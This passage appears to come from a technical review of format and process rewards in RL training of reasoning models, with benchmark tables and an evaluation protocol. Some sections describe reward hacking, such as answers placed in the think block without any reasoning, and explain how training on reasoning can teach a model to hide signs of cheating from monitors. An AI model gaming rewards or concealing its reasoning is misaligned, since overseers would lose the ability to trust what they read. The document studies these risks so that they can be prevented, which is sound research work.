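| ScienceWorld, 32B | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.624 |

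The TextWorld rows are the fairest test because the two versions predicted about equally well. With the 0.5B model, the predictions were nearly identical, but the strict version's states scored 30% higher. The 57% gain that the paper highlights comes from the 4B model on ScienceWorld, where the leaky version also predicted far worse, so that gap may reflect a generally weaker model as well as an unused state.

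The strict version had a larger advantage when the models had to predict several steps ahead without seeing the real descriptions. After nine steps on TextWorld, the 4B model's state score was 0.210 with the strict version and 0.106 with the leaky version.

Hiding the history didn't produce this advantage on its own. The researchers added the rewards one at a time to the strict 4B model on TextWorld and measured its predictions:

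| Rewards | One step ahead | Nine steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.733 | 0.408 |
| Plus the format discount | 0.685 | 0.345 |
| Plus support | 0.730 | 0.541 |
| Plus deduplication | 0.729 | 0.562 |
| Plus ablation | 0.729 | 0.570 |

With the prediction reward alone, most states were invalid. The format discount fixed the structure but made the predictions worse. Adding the support reward brought the one-step score almost back to its original level and raised the nine-step score well above where it started. The strict model beat the leaky model's nine-step score of 0.433 only after the researchers added a reward for content.

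The strict states were still far from complete or accurate. In one published example, the strict model's state wrongly listed the cookbook as fried. The same state did include the corridor and an open passage to the kitchen, and the model correctly predicted a corridor where the leaky model predicted a bathroom.

The method also made each training step take 58% longer than with ordinary GRPO. The first call summarises the history once, and later calls can't recover anything the summary leaves out. The rewards relied on programs that turn the games' descriptions into facts, and such programs would be harder to write for ordinary text. The experiments didn't test whether better states help an agent plan or complete tasks.

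A developer could split the pen problem in a similar way, with one call that turns the story into a record and another that answers from the record alone. If the first call includes the question, though, the record can contain just the answer, 13. If the question comes later and might be either "how many packs?" or "how many pens are left over?", the record has to contain both 150 and 12. This design suits an agent's memory, where one record serves many later questions. It works less well for a single maths problem, because the model needs the question before it can start reasoning.

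### Paying for correct intermediate answers

When the model needs access to the whole prompt throughout, the developer can check the intermediate content instead. Xie, Qiu and colleagues trained models to alternate between thinking and answering in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For a question about where a film's director was born, the first answer block would name the director and the last would give the birthplace.

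Each correct intermediate answer could earn a reward, but only if three conditions held:

- The final answer was correct.
- The format was valid.
- Accuracy in the current batch hadn't fallen by more than a small margin since the previous one.

The purpose was to make the model learn to get the final answer right before it optimised the steps. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Proximal Policy Optimization, average accuracy over five datasets was as follows:

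| Reward for intermediate answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.6% |
| Always paid | 39.2% |
| Conditional, with credit for each correct answer | 47.8% |
| Conditional, only if all are correct | 48.9% |
| Conditional, with more for earlier answers | 50.1% |

The same model reached 42.0% with ordinary training, where it does all its thinking before answering. Rewarding intermediate answers unconditionally was slightly worse than not rewarding them, while the best conditional version gained 8.5 points. For the 7B model, the gain was 3.9 points. Xie and colleagues didn't test the conditions separately, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from requiring a correct final answer. They also chose the checkpoint with the highest test score for each training method, which probably inflates all the results somewhat.

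Another comparison suggests that the intermediate answers influenced the reasoning that followed. When the model gave all its partial answers at the end of its reasoning, the reward raised average accuracy over four datasets from 31.7% to only 33.1%. When the model gave them along the way, the reward raised accuracy from 34.6% to 44.9%.

The main weakness is that someone has to know the intermediate answers. Xie and colleagues trained on logic puzzles and multi-step questions that came with intermediate answers. Their model did much better on graduate-level science questions, which weren't in its training data, but it scored 31.3% on MATH, about a point below a model trained the ordinary way.

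Jin and colleagues, who compared training search agents with and without a format reward, also tried rewarding intermediate content, with worse results. They added 0.1 to the score of a wrong answer in valid format if the retrieved documents contained the right answer, to give the model some credit for a good search that it then failed to use.

| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
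|---|---|---|
| 3B base, PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| 3B base, GRPO | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| 7B base, PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| 7B base, GRPO | 42.0% | 41.0% |

Three of the four averages fell, and in a separate test with the 7B model, larger retrieval rewards did more harm. Jin and colleagues suggest that the accuracy reward already teaches good searching, since a good search makes a right answer more likely. They also think that checking for the exact answer string may restrict the agent's searches too much. If a question asks where a film's director was born, for instance, a useful first search would find the director's name, but it would get no retrieval reward.

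The two designs also reward different outputs. The conditional reward scores correct answers with correct steps above other correct answers. The retrieval reward is available only to wrong answers, so it narrows the score gap between right and wrong answers. This may partly explain the different results, although the tasks and models also differ.

### Checking the text itself

Most tasks lack known intermediate answers, so other researchers have rewarded or penalised properties of the reasoning text that a program can estimate.

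In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) tried to stop models from answering in the section meant for reasoning. In one example, a model was asked about a patient's itchy eyes. In its think block, it wrote only that the most appropriate treatment was Ketotifen eye drops, and it then chose that option. The output has the right tags and the right answer but no reasoning.

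One penalty compares the think block with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is". A second language model turns the think block and each phrase into vectors, and the penalty applies if the vectors are similar enough. Another penalty applies if too many words come before the think tag.

Two 3B models, one Qwen and one Llama, were trained on 1,000 medical exam questions. On 200 test questions from the same source, the Qwen model's violation rate fell from 23% without the penalties to 5% with them, and its accuracy rose from 34% to 40%. The Llama model's violation rate fell from 11% to 6%. On health questions from another benchmark, the Qwen model's violation rate fell again, but the Llama model's rose from 32% to 36% and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%.

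These tests are small, and they measured violations with the same kind of detector used in training. A model could pass by learning to avoid the listed phrases while still giving no reasoning. In a separate test of the detector's thresholds, at most 1% of outputs leaked the answer even without the penalties, while 13% had too much text before the think tag. Most of the improvement in that test was therefore in layout, and the test provides little evidence about the penalty for leaked answers.

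A richer check uses the order of the reasoning steps. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, used a language model to label each step with one of 20 activities, such as "Formulate Strategy" or "Simplify Expression". Their reward, TACReward, compares the sequence of labels with that of a stronger teacher model. It combines measures of how many of the teacher's steps are missing and how many extra steps the student's process allows.

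If the teacher takes five steps and the student takes the first four but skips the final check, the two sequences differ by one step out of a possible nine. The score for missing steps is then 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. The content of the steps has no direct effect on this score, so a student that applies the wrong formula gets the same score as one that applies the right formula.

Lee and colleagues added this reward to the accuracy and format rewards and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 240 steps with four algorithms. The average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 19.9% to 22.5% with GRPO and fell from 22.3% to 20.8% with Proximal Policy Optimization. The largest gain came with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that treats each output as a single unit. Lee and colleagues report that the average rose from 17.2% to 32.5%, but the individual scores after training average 30.7%. More than half of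 the improvement came from one Korean entrance exam, where the score rose from 16.7% to 53.3%.

The teacher didn't need to be highly accurate. When the researchers replaced a teacher that was 94% accurate with one that was 68% accurate, a 1.5B student scored about 3 to 7 points lower on four of seven benchmarks and little or no lower on the others. Tolerating a weaker teacher makes the method cheaper to use, but also confirms that the reward measures how reasoning is organised rather than whether it is true. The list of activities is specific to maths, so another subject would need its own.

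For factual questions, *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether each sentence is true. A small model picks out the sentence's subject and object, and a program counts how often their words appear near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence loses 0.2 if the count is zero and gains 0.1 if it is at least 20. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20.

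The training algorithm applied each sentence's reward to the words of that sentence rather than to the whole output. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 32.6% with rewards only for correct answers and valid format, and 37.7% with the sentence rewards added. Averaging the sentence rewards over the whole output gave 35.5%, so applying each reward to its own sentence helped.

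The reasoning itself improved less. An automatic fact checker found support for 83.7% of the untrained model's claims and 85.0% of the trained model's. Fan and colleagues didn't report this figure for the model trained without sentence rewards, so even this small gain may come partly from the other rewards. False statements can also contain familiar pairs of words, so "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would probably earn the full bonus.

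### What a reader can learn from the structure

Some people read a model's reasoning to oversee it, for example to check whether a coding agent plans to cheat on its tests. Reasoning tags help because they let a person or program find the reasoning in every output. A format reward trains the model to use the tags, but it doesn't ensure that the text inside them truthfully describes how the model reached its answer.

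A reward can also make the text easier to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained the later DeepSeek-R1 with a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the target language. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this caused "a slight degradation" in performance, which the company accepted because people prefer readable text. A misleading explanation would still earn the full language consistency reward if it were written entirely in the target language.

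Rewards that judge the content of the reasoning create a harder problem for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that training a model's reasoning to look a certain way might make it a less faithful record of the model's decisions. If training penalises signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning, the model can get a higher reward either by behaving better or by leaving those signs out. A reviewer who finds no such signs can't tell which happened.

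The same paper points out that training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning, even when no reward is computed from it. Developers may use the reasoning to find and fix faults in their training tasks, and over many training runs this could favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal the faults they exploit. Rewarding only the outcome is also risky, because it gives the model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable.

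*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) takes a more hopeful approach and trains for monitorability directly. This requires a measure of monitorability, and the model could learn to score well on it without becoming easier to oversee. The detector for leaked answers has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

DeepSeek used a learned reward model for helpfulness that scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. Its learned reward model for safety scored the reasoning as well, to catch harmful content there. Scoring the reasoning for safety makes sense if users will see it, but it makes the absence of harmful content in the reasoning weaker evidence about what the language model would do.

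Checking only for tags puts little pressure on the words between them. For a developer who wants reviewers to look for warning signs in the reasoning, rewarding its layout is therefore safer than penalising those signs. If the content also needs a reward, grading facts that a program can check independently, such as intermediate answers, is safer than grading how honest or careful the reasoning sounds.

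Hiding the history from the predictor gives a reader stronger assurance, because any information from the history that affects the prediction has to pass through text the reader can see. But the words may not have their usual meaning. A model could learn to write "closed" for an open fridge, read it back as "open", and still predict perfectly. Gao and colleagues' support reward discourages such a code, since it is given when the facts in the state match those in the description. They could also compare the states with the game's own record, which developers rarely have outside a simulation.

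## Judging what the model learned

Developers usually judge a format reward by the model's score on a benchmark. That score can double while the model gets hardly any better at the task, because many benchmarks give zero to an answer that the grading program can't read.

### Splitting a score into validity and skill

If every invalid output scores zero, then

measured accuracy = validity rate × accuracy among valid outputs

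Suppose half of a model's outputs have a valid format before training, and 60% of those are correct. After training, 98% have a valid format, and 61% of those are correct.

| | Validity rate | Accuracy among valid outputs | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| After | 98% | 61% | 59.8% |

The score rises by 29.8 points. It would have reached 58.8% if only validity had changed, so better answers seem to account for about one point of the rise.

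However, the valid outputs before and after training are different samples. The untrained model may have used the format mostly on easy problems, in which case its 60% accuracy on valid outputs would overstate its ability. Suppose that 30% of its invalid outputs also contained the right answer. The model was then solving 45% of all problems before training and about 60% afterwards, a large improvement that can't be seen in the split. If 70% of the invalid outputs contained the right answer, the model was solving 65% before training, and training made it worse.

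The developer can tell these cases apart with lenient grading, either by accepting the right answer anywhere in the output or by having another language model judge whether it is there. Lenient grading introduces its own errors, so it works best as a second measure alongside the strict score.

### Training on format alone

Another way to find out how much format contributes is to reward only format. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two GRPO runs on 17,000 competition maths problems. One run rewarded correct answers, while the other gave a reward of 1 to any output in valid mathematical format, even if the answer was wrong.

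With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised version of Qwen2.5, the two runs improved together for about 15 steps. Xin and colleagues attribute about 85% of the total improvement to this early phase. After 100 steps, the format-only run had barely improved further. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, an easier American competition. The last column shows the format-only gain as a share of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

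| Starting model | Untrained | Format only | Correct answers | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama with extra maths training) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 58% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral with extra maths training) | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

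The gaps of one or two points for the Qwen models mean little, since a single AIME problem moves the average by 1.1 points. The gaps for the Llama and Mistral models are large enough to suggest that correct answers mattered more for those models.

Xin and colleagues also measured validity and accuracy separately for the 7B model on MATH-500. Dividing accuracy by validity gives the accuracy among valid outputs, assuming invalid ones scored zero.

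| Training | Measured accuracy | Validity rate | Accuracy among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Format only | 70.1% | 96.3% | 72.8% |
| Correct answers | 74.0% | 95.0% | 77.9% |

Higher validity explains about 6.4 of the 8.4 points that the format-only run gained, but only 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained from rewarding correct answers. The remaining 2 or so points in the format-only run suggest that the model learned more than format, even though the reward covered only format. A run that matches the format-only score at first may still be learning something else.

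The untrained model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 when given 64 tries per problem. With the same number of tries, it solved 94.0% after format-only training and 94.4% after training on correct answers. On this test, training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

### Looking for answers outside the box

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. They compared an accuracy reward with a reward for any answer the grading program could extract.

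| Reward | MATH-500 | Average of six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Format only | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Accuracy | 72.8% | 35.0% |

The model trained with the accuracy reward scored 7.4 points higher on MATH-500 than the model whose reward didn't use correct answers, even though both boxed their answers about equally often. Training without correct answers still produced most of the improvement over the untrained model.

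A further experiment shows why the format-only baseline is worth running. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on just the last step of the sail problem, finding the cube root of 2,048, the accuracy reward raised the six-benchmark average by 12.4 points to 30.0%. That is only 1.3 points above the 28.7% reached with a format reward on a set of 1,209 problems.

In an additional, lenient check, another language model (QwQ-32B) judged whether each output in the one-problem run contained the right answer anywhere, boxed or not.

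| Training step | Outputs with a box | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

The two measures rose together, so the model wasn't simply putting answers it already had into boxes. Many of its early outputs may never have reached an answer. About 40% of the untrained model's outputs on MATH-500 ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A format reward discourages this because an output that repeats itself until it runs out of room can't receive the reward. The model could therefore have improved early on by learning to finish its answers, without getting better at maths. The four-point rise after step 60 is better evidence of improved reasoning, because the share of boxed answers had stopped growing by then.

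### Models that already follow instructions

Instruction-tuned models usually have less format to learn. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six such models with a reward for confidence, which is higher when the model concentrates its probability on fewer next tokens. This reward doesn't require correct answers, so they also trained versions with a reward only for format to check whether the gains came just from formatting.

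| Instruction-tuned model | MATH-500: untrained | Format only | Confidence | GPQA: untrained | Format only | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 17.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 53.3% | 54.8% | 20.6% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.8% | 55.8% | 59.7% | 24.7% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 74.4% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 24.4% | 27.6% | 28.5% |
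| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.4% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 22.5% | 34.0% | 40.0% |

On MATH-500, the format reward added between 0.3 and 3.9 points, far less than it added to the untuned Qwen2.5-Math models. It added more on GPQA. Five of the six untrained models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, which suggests that the grading program couldn't parse some of their answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the confidence reward added 17.5 points on GPQA, but the format reward alone added 11.5.

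The confidence reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons across five benchmarks, so models trained with it probably learned more than format. The small gains from the format-only reward may not have come from learning the format. When Prabhudesai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct random rewards of 0 or 1, its average over the five benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.8%, the same average it reached with the format-only reward.

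### Why results on Qwen2.5-Math may not carry over

Random rewards have an even larger effect on Qwen2.5-Math. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five different rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
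| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, half the time | 21.4 points |
| Any non-empty box | 13.8 points |

Rewards with no useful information almost never improved Llama and OLMo models. A developer who tested a new format reward only on Qwen2.5-Math could therefore see a 14-point gain but learn little about the reward.

Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to the model's existing use of Python. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to at least 90%. When the researchers gave the format reward only to answers without Python, it no longer improved the model, while rewarding correct answers without Python still helped. This test may underestimate the benefit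 of format, since it also pushed the model away from writing code, its best method.

The same change had the opposite effect on OLMo2-7B-SFT, which used code in 98% of its answers but did better without it. The ordinary format reward made that model worse, while a version that excluded Python raised its score by 8.9 points. An apparent effect of format can therefore depend on the habits that accompany it, such as writing code.

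In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to the clipping rule in GRPO, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6. Above that range, the rule blocks further increases but allows decreases. Below it, the rule blocks further decreases but allows increases. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the rule can block decreases but never increases. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens more likely. A format reward doesn't need this effect. When Xin and colleagues combined a format reward with one for moderate length, the 7B model still averaged 55.0% without clipping, compared with 56.8% with it.

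Researchers disagree about whether clipping strengthens useful habits or memorised answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% of them from the incomplete text. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems. The MATH-500 problems had evidently leaked into its training data.

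Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily only when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random and wrong rewards sometimes helped slightly on five-step calculations, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the format, but the benefit faded on ten-step ones.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account with an analysis of the model's internal layers, but it treats any question whose answer changes from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems from outside the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math and argues instead that random rewards can help without contamination. The disagreement remains open because clean training problems don't rule out leaked test problems.

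Contamination probably isn't the main reason format rewards help. On three benchmarks with little sign of leakage, Xin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and to 16.3% with the reward for correct answers.

### A baseline that is too low

An untrained model can also score badly because the test's prompt doesn't suit it. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt of irrelevant placeholder text beat the default prompt by 19.4 points. Wu and colleagues found that removing the chat template, the markers that lay a question out as a conversation, greatly improved the untrained model. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the model adapting to the template.

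The measured gain from training also depends on sampling settings. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the untrained 7B model scored 50.8% on MATH-500 when it always chose the most likely token and 61.7% when it sampled with some randomness. The models trained on correct answers scored about 74% either way, so the gain was roughly 23 points under the first setting and 12 under the second.

In Verma's 512-token evaluation, a trained model seemed broken because reasoning used up all the tokens and the answer extractor was too loose. In the repaired test, which accepted only boxed answers, the trained model scored 90.5% and the base model 89.5%.

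That one-point lead isn't evidence of a gain either. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points and the difference between them has one of about 3.0, so the lead is only a third of a standard error. If both models answered the same questions, a paired test is more precise because it uses only the questions on which they disagree. A one-point lead might mean that training fixed 12 answers and broke 10, which is about as weak as evidence of improvement as 12 heads in 22 tosses is as evidence of a biased coin.

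In another of Verma's comparisons, a trained 14-billion-parameter model beat its base model on AIME 2024 by 16.7 points with thinking mode off but lost to it by 23.6 points with thinking mode on. Both results are valid, but only the one that matches how people will use the model is relevant to deciding whether to release it.

### An evaluation protocol

1. **Test the untrained model with the same script.** Keep the questions, prompt, token limit, sampling settings and extractor the same. Try several prompts on the untrained model, since a trained model that beats only the worst of them may have learned nothing but the prompt. Record validity, strict accuracy and lenient accuracy for both models.

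2. **Train a format-only baseline.** Use the same data and number of steps as the main run. The difference between the two runs estimates what rewarding correct answers added. To find out what the format reward added, compare the main run with one at a format weight of zero instead.

3. **Repeat the comparison on a second model family.** If the first model was a Qwen, use a Llama or an OLMo. Include test problems that someone wrote or generated after the models' release, so that memorised answers can't help.

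4. **Run several seeds.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about 15.7 × σ² / Δ² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. Verma measured a σ of about 5 points, which means 16 runs per version for a five-point difference and nearly 100 for a two-point one. With a σ of 1.5 points, nine runs would be enough to detect two points. A developer who can't afford the runs should treat a small difference as unresolved.

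5. **Plot each reward separately.** Add curves for the truncation rate and for accuracy on held-out questions, and use at least 500 questions to choose between checkpoints. At 50% accuracy, 500 questions give a margin of error of 4.4 points, compared with 16 points for 36 questions. In Verma's runs, the training curves lagged behind the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps, so a short flat stretch isn't a good reason to stop.

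### From symptom to first check

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stays at zero | Truncated or unreadable outputs | Truncation rate, then a few raw outputs |
| Validity rises but accuracy stays flat | Problems too hard for the model | Share of groups with any correct answer |
| Reward is flat and most groups have identical scores | No differences to learn from | Difficulty of the training problems |
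| Reward is flat but scores within groups differ | Slow learning | Held-out accuracy 50 to 100 steps later |
| Reward rises while held-out accuracy falls | A side reward that is easier to earn | Separate curve for each reward |
| Training collapses under a strict format penalty | Correct but invalid outputs scoring too low | Counts of the four correct/valid cases |
| Strict accuracy rises but lenient accuracy doesn't | Answers moving to where the extractor looks | Invalid outputs from before training |
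| Strict and lenient accuracy both jump early | The model learning to finish its answers | Repetition and truncation before training |
| The format-only run does just as well | Little benefit from rewarding correct answers | Accuracy among valid outputs in both runs |
| The gain appears in only one model family | Habits from pretraining | A random-reward run on the same model |
| The gain appears only on older benchmarks | Memorised problems | Newly written or generated problems |
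| The gain disappears under another prompt | A baseline that was too low | The untrained model with its best prompt |
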